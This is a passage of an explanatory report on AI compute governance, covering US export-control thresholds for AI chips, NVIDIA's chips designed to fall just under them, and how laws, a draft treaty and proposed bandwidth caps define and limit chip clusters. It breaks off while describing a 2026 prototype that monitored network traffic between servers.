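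That 400 Gbit/s port carries 50 GB/s, or 25 times the limit. A modern data-centre switch's classification therefore depends mostly on whether it was specially designed to combine computers. Passive equipment and network access controllers remain exempt.

APP is a poor measure of AI hardware because it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, and developers often train models with 16-bit numbers. A chip that could handle only 16-bit numbers would have an APP of zero, and so would 100,000 of them on the fastest network available. CTP would have counted each 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit operation.

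The United States adopted the most recent Wassenaar changes to 4A003 in a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023). US regulations still require licence applications for computers in this category to state an APP, according to a copy on CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. AI chips and the computers that contain them have had separate entries since 2022, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added matching paragraphs to nine other entries on the list.

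## Why did the United States adopt a limit on chip data rates and then drop it?

The older computer controls did not count 16-bit arithmetic, so the United States needed a new measure when it decided to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added entry 3A090 to the control list, with conditions on both a chip's processing power and the rate at which it can exchange data. The bureau removed the data-rate condition a year later, after NVIDIA had designed chips to fall just under it.

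### The 2022 test

A chip fell under 3A090 if it met both of these conditions:

1. It had, or was programmable to have, a total two-way transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more over all its inputs and outputs, not counting connections to volatile memory.
2. Its processing score was 4,800 or more.

The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

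The 600 GB/s limit counted both directions together, so it allowed just under 300 GB/s each way. It excluded transfers to volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. An H100 exchanges data with its own memory at 3,350 GB/s, so without the exclusion, memory traffic alone would have put it far over the limit. The exclusion left a theoretical gap, because two chips that read and wrote the same external memory could have exchanged data over connections that the limit didn't count.

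The words "have or are programmable to have" cover speed that is present but disabled. If a manufacturer builds a chip with 900 GB/s of links and sets its firmware to use only 400, the chip still counts at 900 as long as a change of settings could restore the rest. It counts at 400 if the manufacturer has permanently destroyed the extra links. The phrase doesn't specify who must be able to reprogram the chip. Read literally, it covers speed that only the manufacturer can unlock, which the 2006 guide to computer exports would have let an exporter disregard.

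This was a capability rule for single chips. A chip's total input and output caps the combined rate of all its routes, so cables, switches and relays did not affect the result. Exporters could apply the test from a data sheet, since they had to use the highest rate the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. But the test did not limit quantity, so a customer could have connected any number of chips rated at 599 GB/s. A separate part of the 2022 rule restricted chips destined for supercomputers in China.

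The thresholds were based on NVIDIA's A100, its main data-centre chip at the time. In August 2022, NVIDIA told investors in a regulatory filing that the government had begun to require licences for the A100, the coming H100, and any future NVIDIA chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing and chip-to-chip speed. The A100 has a score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink, both close to the October thresholds.

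Requiring both conditions spared products that calculate quickly but exchange data slowly. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores above 4,800, but it has no NVLink and exchanges data only through an ordinary expansion slot, at about 64 GB/s. The same rule had a much broader test, 3A991.p, which a chip met if it reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. The Bureau could accept either condition there because the entry carried only light controls, aimed at countries such as Iran and North Korea, whereas it normally refused licences to export 3A090 chips to China.

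### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA responded with the A800 and then the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The table includes the expansion-slot connection (PCIe) because the test counted all inputs and outputs.

| Chip | Processing score | NVLink, both directions | PCIe, both directions | Total | Over both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 664 GB/s | Yes |
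| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 464 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 528 GB/s | No |

NVIDIA didn't reduce its chips' processing scores. The H800 scored more than three times the processing threshold but was still legal to sell because its links were slow enough. NVIDIA told Reuters in November 2022 that customers couldn't program the A800 to exceed the data-rate limit, which addressed the "programmable" part of the test.

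DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report is the best public account of what a developer could do with these chips. The company trained its 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H800s and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours in total, or about eight weeks on that cluster.

DeepSeek made several design choices to suit the slower links:

- It avoided tensor parallelism during training.
- It scheduled the work so that chips computed on one portion of text while data from another portion was travelling.
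- It sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that traffic compared with 16-bit numbers.
- It limited each token to experts in at most four servers.

Some of this took computing power. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or 15%, to manage communication, although an H100 would also have needed some units for the same job. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run on H100s, so the full effect of the slower links is unknown.

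The network between servers was as fast as in a typical H100 cluster. Each chip's network card carried 50 GB/s each way. The export limit had cut the speed inside a server from 450 to 200 GB/s each way, but that was still four times the speed between servers.

### What replaced the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its revision in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published the model, so it wasn't reacting to that result. The Bureau wrote in the rule that it had learned that certain chips outside the controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside them. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around the parameter the Bureau removed.

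The new test uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the old score with a more precise definition. It adds performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres

The area includes only circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors, which usually means manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. It excludes separate memory stacks. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of about 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4.

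The Bureau added density to stop customers from buying more of a smaller chip to get the same combined power. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 for this reason, but that change alone would have caught gaming chips and obsolete data-centre chips. Density distinguishes a small modern chip from a large old one with the same TPP. The next table shows the 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips.

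| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the government, which can object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the government, which can object |
| Anything lower | – | None under this entry |

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 250 mm² has a density of 6.4 and needs a full licence. If its area were 550 mm², its density would be 2.9 and it would face no licensing requirement. The A800 and H800 both needed full licences because their TPP was above 4,800.

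Physical connections still matter in one respect. CSET explains that exporters have to calculate TPP for everything on a common circuit board, so putting several small chips on one board doesn't avoid the threshold. Joining two boards with a cable, however, doesn't combine their TPP. This part of the test, in place since 2022, works as a wiring rule.

Dropping the speed condition also removed the exemption it had given to gaming cards. The Bureau replaced that exemption with a test of whether a chip was "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Chips not designed or marketed for that use needed only a notice, and only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. CSET expects officials and lawyers to look for features specific to data centres, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket. Fast links can therefore still help to put a chip under the stricter controls, but only as evidence of its purpose,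 with no set speed threshold.

### Was it the wrong quantity or the wrong limit?

The limit may have failed because a chip's total data rate was the wrong thing to measure. Or the Bureau may have measured the right thing but set the limit too high and restricted only chips that met two conditions, so manufacturers could avoid the rule by making chips that missed one of them.

DeepSeek's traffic supports the first explanation. According to its technical report, exchanging data between experts in different servers took about as long as the computing. If DeepSeek had not overlapped the two, utilisation would have been around 50%. The exchange depended mainly on the network cards, which the 600 GB/s limit did not affect. Two-way traffic through one card is 100 GB/s, a sixth of what the rule allowed.

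A limit on total input and output would have had to be below 100 GB/s to slow those cards. But the H800's expansion slot alone can carry 128 GB/s, so a fast chip under that limit could have had neither NVLink nor a full-speed standard slot. The limit would have restricted connections between fast processors and ordinary servers as well as special links for AI.

There is also good evidence that a lower limit would have done more. The rule did constrain DeepSeek's engineers, who gave up tensor parallelism because of the slower links. But by a rough calculation, officials could have lowered the total limit to around 380 GB/s per chip before affecting the final design. Each token went to eight experts in at most four servers, or about two experts per server. At full network speed, the links inside a server therefore had to pass on up to about 100 GB/s each way. DeepSeek reports that an H800's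 NVLink could sustain about 160 GB/s, so the links could have been more than a third slower before they held up this exchange. Training might still have continued below the 380 GB/s limit, because DeepSeek chose four servers per token to suit the links it had and could have chosen differently with slower ones.

The most direct reason the H800 was legal is that the rule joined its two thresholds with "and", so a chip needed a licence only if it met both. NVIDIA could comply by making whichever reduction would hurt its customers less, and it chose to slow the links. If the rule had used "or", the H800 would have needed a licence for its processing score alone. But the rule would then also have covered switch chips, which move far more than 600 GB/s and do little computing. The Bureau would have had to exempt them or accept that it was regulating network equipment too.

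NVIDIA's response to the 2023 revision suggests that manufacturers can design around limits on other quantities as well as data rates. Its H20, designed for China after the revision, has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Because the revised rule didn't limit links, NVIDIA gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink, along with faster memory than the H100's. NVIDIA had again reduced what the rule regulated and kept the rest. This time the chip was weak at the heavy computation of pre-training but good at generating text, which is also most of the work in reinforcement learning.

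The "and" in the rule created the loophole, and the United States could have closed it without dropping the data rate limit. But a repaired limit of 600 GB/s, or even 380, would still have left the network between servers unrestricted, and that network connects fast servers into a large cluster.

### Attempts to bring link speed back

The government returned to restricting data rates in April 2025, when it told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. NVIDIA disclosed the requirement in a regulatory filing. The instruction went to one company, and the public control list didn't change.

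It may explain a puzzling claim in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the August 2025 letter, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed a threshold based on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. He described all four as measures the Bureau "already uses", but the published test had contained no limit on interconnect speed since 2023.

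Moolenaar wanted the threshold updated each year. Intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China could make in commercially relevant quantities, and American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better. He also proposed limiting China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

Revising the limit every year would keep it from going out of date, but it would tie the permitted link speed to what Chinese manufacturers can achieve, and interconnect is one of their strengths. In Huawei's largest systems, the Ascend 910C, which the letter identifies as China's leading AI chip, has about 392 GB/s of link bandwidth each way, or 784 GB/s in both directions combined. A threshold set slightly above that would be looser than the one from 2022. The letter also doesn't specify how to combine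 the four measures. If a chip needed a licence only when it exceeded all four, manufacturers could once again avoid the licence requirement by cutting one.

### The limits in December 2026

In January 2026, the government eased its policy on some powerful chips. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' analyses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Officials now consider applications case by case if a chip has

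- a TPP below 21,000, and
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

A chip now has to be below both limits to avoid the strict policy, whereas under the 2022 rule it faced that policy only if it was above both limits. A manufacturer therefore can't exempt an over-powerful chip by cutting only one quantity. NVIDIA's H200 avoids the strict policy, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, but the company's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

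The Bureau didn't set a maximum for interconnect bandwidth, so the H200's 900 GB/s of NVLink doesn't count against it, even though that is well above the 2022 limit. But applicants must declare the figure, which the rule defines as the total two-way rate over all inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. Connections to memory that a chip reaches over an interconnect must count as either interconnect bandwidth or memory bandwidth. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a link uncounted by attaching memory to it, as it might have done under the 2022 definition.

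An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the chips' data rates and processing power are no higher than declared. A chip may be able to go faster than it does in a test, so the laboratory would also need to check every port and rule out hidden settings. If it can do that reliably, the government will have most of what it needs to enforce an interconnect limit again.

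Limiting memory bandwidth makes sense if officials are worried about running models as well as training them. To produce each token, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so slow memory can leave a fast processor idle. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) searched for chip designs that complied with the existing American limits but ran language models well. The best designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at reading a user's input and 27% faster at generating the answer. The paper also found that combining limits on a chip's architecture with theoretical processing power predicted its performance on real work much more precisely than processing power alone.

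Since December 2024, a separate paragraph, 3A090.c, has also controlled high-bandwidth memory stacks sold on their own if they provide more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre.

The newest rule sets its threshold by the total processing performance (TPP) that customers can use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

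The threshold equals the combined TPP of about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a foreign data centre that rented it a cluster of that size would be well over the threshold, however slow the links. The rule also adds together the processing power of "linked data centers", so connections between buildings do affect the total.

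## When do separate machines count as one cluster in law?

A rule that adds up the processing power of linked data centres needs a test for when they are linked. Any law about clusters needs a similar test, because an owner can use a cluster's machines together or separately. Between 2023 and 2025, a presidential order, a proposed regulation and a draft treaty each defined a cluster. None is in force, but these definitions are the most developed attempts so far, and they differ on whether the same machines count as one cluster.

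### The American reporting definitions

Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". Owners would report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until the Secretary chose other conditions, a cluster counted if its machines were

- all in the same data centre,
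- "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and
- able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI.

An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would take about 101,000 H100s to meet the last condition. But the order didn't specify the length of the numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,500 would be enough. NVIDIA advertises double that speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips certain zeros, and at that rate about 25,000 would be enough.

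In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, and counted operations "without sparsity". It did not specify how many bits each number in those operations should have. Companies would have had to report every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and clusters.

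Dropping the single-data-centre requirement probably mattered more than raising the speed threshold. If a company had 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings, neither building would reach 10<sup>20</sup> 16-bit operations per second. The order would not have covered them, but the proposal could have counted both buildings as one cluster.

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January and required officials to review what the government had done under it. The Bureau never issued a final version of its proposal, so no company has to report under either definition.

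### What "transitively connected" means

A relationship is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. To find the clusters in a data centre under the order, an official could take these steps:

1. Draw the network, with each machine and switch as a point.
2. Erase every link of 100 Gbit/s or less.
3. Treat all the points that some path still joins as one group.
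4. Add up the computing capacity of each group.

Two machines are therefore connected if every link on at least one path between them is above the limit. Switches and other relays don't break the connection, so the order avoids the problem with the GB200 rack, where no cable joins two AI chips directly.

But this method considers only the single best path, while the maximum rate between two machines depends on all their paths together. Suppose two halls each have half of the required computing capacity and are joined by one link of 101 Gbit/s, so they count as one cluster. The gradients of a 671-billion-parameter model, 1.34 TB in all, would take about 106 seconds to cross that link. Twenty links of 90 Gbit/s would carry 1,800 Gbit/s in total and cut the time to about six seconds. But each of those links is below the limit, so the method erases them all and the halls no longer count as one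 cluster.

An official could avoid this result by treating the twenty links as one connection of 1,800 Gbit/s. The order's wording allows that, because "networking of over 100 Gbit/s" could describe a cable, a port or a total. Some adding is unavoidable, since a 400 Gbit/s port often sends its data over four parallel lanes of 100 Gbit/s, and nobody would conclude that such a port is too slow to count. Deciding where to stop adding is harder, especially if the twenty links join twenty different pairs of machines.

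"Data center networking" is also ambiguous in the 2024 proposal. The ambiguity mattered little in the order, which required all the machines to be in one data centre. The proposed regulation kept the phrase but allowed the machines to be anywhere, so an owner with private fibre between two cities could have argued that the fibre was a telecommunications line and didn't count as data center networking. The Bureau's request for comments in the same document mentions only "networking".

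Both texts also lack the words "programmable to have", which appear in the 2022 chip rule. Without them, an owner who set 400 Gbit/s ports to run at 200 could have argued that the network was below the proposal's limit, even though changing the settings would restore the speed.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. No state has adopted it, and its drafters accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

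Every "covered chip cluster" would have to be in a monitored facility under the draft. *Article II*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the term to cover groups of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips can form a networked group in any of three ways.

| The chips | What the test concerns |
|---|---|
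| "are physically co-located" | Place |
| have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between hosts (roughly, servers) | Capability |
| "are networked to perform workloads together" | Use |

The limit of 16 comes from the training thresholds. For 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, the drafters' notes on If Anyone Builds It give 7.3 days for 16 H100s to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner of an unmonitored group could therefore do a small training run but would find a prohibited one impractical. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so hobbyists would rarely have that many.

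The choice of 25 Gbit/s had a similar purpose. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters wanted a speed slower than AI interconnects but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Ordinary people would then never break the rule by accident, and nobody could join unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model.

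These aims help explain the "or", which means an owner has to fail all three tests to escape. If the tests were joined by "and", failing any one would be enough, much as NVIDIA did when it slowed the H800's links. Chips in one building count even when they are unplugged, which is sensible because someone could connect them in an afternoon. Chips in different cities count if they have a fast link, and nobody has to prove what they send over it. If the link is slow, they count only if they work together.

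The disadvantage is that the definition also covers hardware nobody would normally call a cluster, such as seventeen boxed H100s in a distributor's warehouse, because they are physically co-located. The drafters may well want that, since they intend to bring nearly all AI chips under monitoring.

The definition is even broader if read literally, because it begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and any seventeen H100s in the world are a set. That reading would make the three tests unnecessary. But the drafters' examples include three eight-chip H100 servers "residing in the same building", and they would have had no reason to mention the building if location didn't matter.

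### Adding up bandwidth between hosts

The treaty measures bandwidth as "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis". This works well for parallel links, because twenty links of 90 Gbit/s add up to 1,800 Gbit/s. But the treaty doesn't specify which bandwidths to add.

Suppose *n* servers in different towns each have four H100s and a 1 Gbit/s internet connection. There are at least three ways to calculate the total.

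| Method | Total in Gbit/s | Servers needed to exceed 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Add the connection of every server | *n* | 26 |
| Add the rate between every pair of servers | *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 | 8 |
| Take the capacity between two equal halves | *n* ÷ 2 | 52 |

The pair method counts the same connection many times, since a server with a 1 Gbit/s connection can't send 1 Gbit/s to seven others at once. The method based on halves comes closest to measuring how fast the whole group could exchange data. The drafters' words fit the other two methods better, but under both of those, adding servers can push the total past 25 Gbit/s even though each server's connection is no faster. Ordinary owners in different households could then exceed the limit, which the drafters were trying to prevent. The definition also doesn't require the chips to have a common owner.

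### Five cases

The table applies the three definitions to the same arrangements of machines. In each case, the total computing capacity is one and a half times the definition's threshold, split equally across the gap or link, so neither half is large enough to count alone. At 16-bit rates, the total is about 152,000 H100s for the order and the proposal, and 24 for the treaty.

| Case | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | Draft treaty |
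|---|---|---|---|
| One hall, no network between machines | No | No | Yes, by place |
| Two sites, one 10 Gbit/s link | No | No | Yes if they work together, otherwise unclear |
| Two sites, one 800 Gbit/s link | No | Yes, if the link is "data center networking" | Yes, by bandwidth |
| A chain of machines in one hall, with 400 Gbit/s links except for one of 10 Gbit/s in the middle | No | No | Yes, by place |
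| One hall, with twenty 90 Gbit/s links between its halves | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, by place and by bandwidth |

The two American answers for the hall with no network are a little less certain than they look. The order referred to a "potential" cluster, which might include machines that the owner had not yet connected. Under the proposal, an owner who planned to install a fast network within six months would have had to report the plan. Hardly anyone would leave 152,000 H100s unconnected except during construction, but a university might easily have 24 in separate workstations.

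The treaty also leaves unclear which cables count towards its total, and this matters for the two sites with a slow link. Twelve H100s usually need two servers, joined by a cable that may carry 400 Gbit/s. If cables inside each site count, the chips are over the limit whatever joins the sites. If only the 10 Gbit/s link between the sites counts, the two sites would be a cluster when they use it for low-communication training, but not when they serve separate customers.

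WhiteFibre sells two data centres 83 km apart, joined by 12 strands of optical fibre, as one logical cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). A version with 152,000 H100s would have been outside the order because the machines are in two data centres. If one site had reached 10<sup>20</sup> on its own, the order would have applied, but it was unclear whether the owner also had to report the other site's capacity.

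The order applied the same definition to foreign customers who rented computing power from American companies. By default, it treated their models as potentially useful for malicious hacking only if they were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster of this kind. A training run of any size split across two data centres would not have met that test if each centre was below the capacity threshold.

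In the chain, the slow link divides the machines into two groups, and neither reaches the American threshold. A second route around the slow link would join the two groups again if all its links were fast enough. If the chain ran through several buildings instead of one hall, the treaty's sum would include the 400 Gbit/s links and put the chips over the limit, even though the two halves could exchange data at only 10 Gbit/s.

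The American threshold is more than 6,000 times the treaty's, which makes a narrow definition easier to defend. An owner with 100,000 H100s has almost certainly paid for a fast network, and the government needed to hear from only a handful of well-known companies. The treaty also covers groups of chips small enough to fit in a cupboard, whose owners may never have built a network.

### The memory limit

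In April 2026, MIRI amended the treaty's definition to also cover groups of chips with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, because training spread over many small sites had become feasible. That is the total memory of 16 H100s, at 80 GB each. A group is now covered if it exceeds either the memory limit or the computing limit. Ten H200s, for example, have the same processing power as ten H100s, which is below the computing limit, but they exceed the memory limit because each has 141 GB.

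Limiting the total memory of a group of chips restricts how large a model the group can easily train by itself, because the chips have to hold the model's parameters, gradients and other working data during training. The limit is also easy to check, because an inspector who knows the type and number of chips can work out their memory and computing capacity without tracing cables or measuring how fast they exchange data.

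MIRI's explanation of the amended definition uses the term "high-bandwidth memory", the fast memory stacks beside a data-centre chip, but the definition itself uses "accelerator memory", which would presumably include the slower memory on gaming cards. The version on the book's website still had only the computing limit in June 2026.

Neither size limit replaces the tests for place, bandwidth and use, because someone still has to decide which chips to add together. A regulator could avoid that decision by limiting all the chips an owner has, wherever they are, but it would then have to identify the real owner, which can be difficult when companies own other companies.

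### Forbidden but hard to enforce

Even before the amendment, the treaty prohibited unmonitored training across small sites, because it counts chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, whatever the speed of the connection between them. But as MIRI puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector who found one small group of chips would see nothing illegal, because the group would be below the size limit. The owner could deny that it worked with any others, and to prove a violation the inspector would need evidence that the groups had been used together.

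One response is to leave undetectable connections out of the rule. The drafters' notes on If Anyone Builds It mention the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which didn't ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. MIRI instead keeps the prohibition and looks for evidence that doesn't depend on finding a connection. A clear benefit of keeping it is that the owner has still broken the agreement even if the evidence turns up years later.

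Registers of chips are one source of such evidence. To build one, governments would first locate as many existing chips as they could, using sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with people who build data centres. They would then track new chips from the factory. If a country's records listed 50,000 chips and inspectors could find only 45,000, the owners would have to explain the other 5,000, however those chips were connected.

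The drafters expect smaller groups of chips to be harder to find. They consider 100,000 chips easy to find and 10,000 probably easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think groups below 100 may be quite difficult. They describe their threshold of 16 as likely to be challenging. Even so, they do not require every chip to be registered. They require only "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain after the first count.

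Whistleblowers can reveal what the chips are for, which neither a register nor a cable can show. The treaty would offer incentives and legal protection to researchers who report secret projects. MIRI argues that training across many sites would need so many technicians that someone would probably reveal it.

The United States and China could also demand inspections, at random or at a site one of them suspected. Inspectors could establish a violation by finding evidence at one site that its chips had been working with chips elsewhere, so they would not have to measure the bandwidth of every route. That evidence might also lead them to the rest of the network.

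MIRI concludes that these methods together make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That is plausible for a project with thousands of chips and a large staff, but nobody has tested it. The argument depends heavily on the first count of chips, because later checks against the register can't reveal that an unregistered chip is missing. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that advances in AI or in how developers build it would make the agreement less effective.

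### Connection tests in force in late 2026

The American remote-access rule of November 2026 contains a connection test, because it adds up the computing power that linked data centres provide to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This description sets no minimum speed, so the test mainly concerns how the data centres are used, like the treaty's "networked to perform workloads together".

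Suppose a Chinese company rents about 1,140 H100s abroad, one and a half times the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, in each of the five arrangements. The three in a single hall exceed the threshold because the rule adds up everything the company rents in one data centre, regardless of the network. Whether two sites count as one cluster depends on how the operator runs them. They could count as one with only a 10 Gbit/s link if the operator manages them as one service, and they might not with an 800 Gbit/s link if it carries only occasional backups.

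It is unclear whether data centres must do all three things in the description to count as linked. An ordinary cloud company may share resources, balance workloads and copy data between its sites without training a model across them. Two sites that train one model together share a workload, but they may have little reason to copy customers' data. If the Bureau required all three, it could count the cloud company's sites as linked but not the two that train a model together.

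Other parts of the rule also depend on how computing power is used. The rule counts only the computing power provided to the companies concerned, and the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these companies from the rest.

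American officials have little experience applying such a test to rented computers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the earlier policy to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau decided that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. So until November 2026, the Bureau did not need to decide when rented machines in different buildings counted as one cluster. It is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up data centres as key issues for companies to raise.

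Several older export rules also depend on connections, such as shared memory or a common circuit board, but none of them sets a speed at which separate AI servers become one cluster. A presidential order on faster permits for data centres does not have to define a cluster, because it covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.

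## Would a cap on data between groups of chips prevent joint training?

A government that can't settle which machines form a cluster could try to keep them from working together. The usual proposal is to divide a data centre's chips into pods and limit the data that enters or leaves each pod. The owner could still run models for users on each pod but would struggle to train one large model across many pods.

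### Where the limit goes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. Kulp and colleagues called such a pod a fixed set because the manufacturer would decide which chips belonged to it. Scher and Thiergart moved the limit to networking equipment so that owners could add it to chips they already have. Equipment is easier to change than chips, which helps if training large models becomes safe and the parties want to relax the rules, but also helps a government that decides to leave the agreement.

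O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips, which would let a regulator change the permitted group size later. The regulator would still need to limit data between groups, because two groups of the permitted size could otherwise train together over any connection the count left out.

With a limit round the whole pod, an exchange between pods can't be faster than

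minimum exchange time = data that must leave the pod ÷ total capacity at the pod's edge

This formula doesn't depend on anything inside the pod, so the owner can't get the data out any sooner by rewiring the chips, and an inspector doesn't need a wiring diagram. By contrast, the American limit of 600 GB/s per chip slowed the links inside servers but not the network between them.

To prevent joint training, though, the cap has to apply to fairly small groups of chips. If it applied only at a whole cluster's outer connection, where *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes monitoring, all the chips in the building could still train a model together.

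### Choosing the number

Scher and Thiergart calculated their illustrative limit for pods of 128 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. They started from ordinary data parallelism and worked down:

1. Each pod sends about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s.
2. Low-communication training might exchange data a hundredth as often and compress it 100-fold, which would reduce the rate to 13.1 MB/s.
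3. To make even that run take about 100 times as long, the limit has to be about 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) in each direction.

They also estimated that a pod serving users takes in at most 85 KB/s of text (40,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each). Their cap is only about one and a half times that. They expect compression could reduce the text to less than one bit per token, or under 5 KB/s for the pod, which would leave more room under the cap.

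Estimates from 2026 put legitimate traffic much higher. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure of 1.4 MB/s for a 72-chip server is eleven times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Newer chips account for part of the difference. The model probably accounts for another part, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only a few of its experts for each token and so processes text faster.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the verification company Lucid Computing, allows 5 to 6 MB/s for text entering a 72-chip rack, including encryption and formatting overhead. A rack that receives many images might need 30 to 60 MB/s, so the design sets its cap at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s).

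At the other extreme, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* divides Google's monthly text traffic among all of its chips and gets about 20 KB/s for a rack equivalent to roughly 100 H100s. It suggests a limit of 100 KB/s. But the average includes chips that are idle or doing other work, so a limit only five times that average could slow a rack at full load.

| Proposal | Chips in the pod | Cap | Cap per chip |
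|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* | About 100 H100-equivalents | 100 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 chips | 125 MB/s | 1,700 KB/s |

The caps per chip differ more than a thousandfold, so "a bandwidth cap" could mean very different policies. A cap set per pod also needs to scale with the number of chips or come with a minimum pod size. Otherwise, an owner who splits 128 chips into sixteen pods of eight gets sixteen times the bandwidth for the same computing power.

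### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, with a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link between the servers. Each server was in effect a pod of two chips.

A small program on each server read the network counters, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. The database raised an alert if traffic went above 1 MB/s or if the total passed 2 GB in an hour.

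They then took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral mixture-of-experts model and trained each further on web text. For inference, they served a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from a single server, and generated images and five-second videos.

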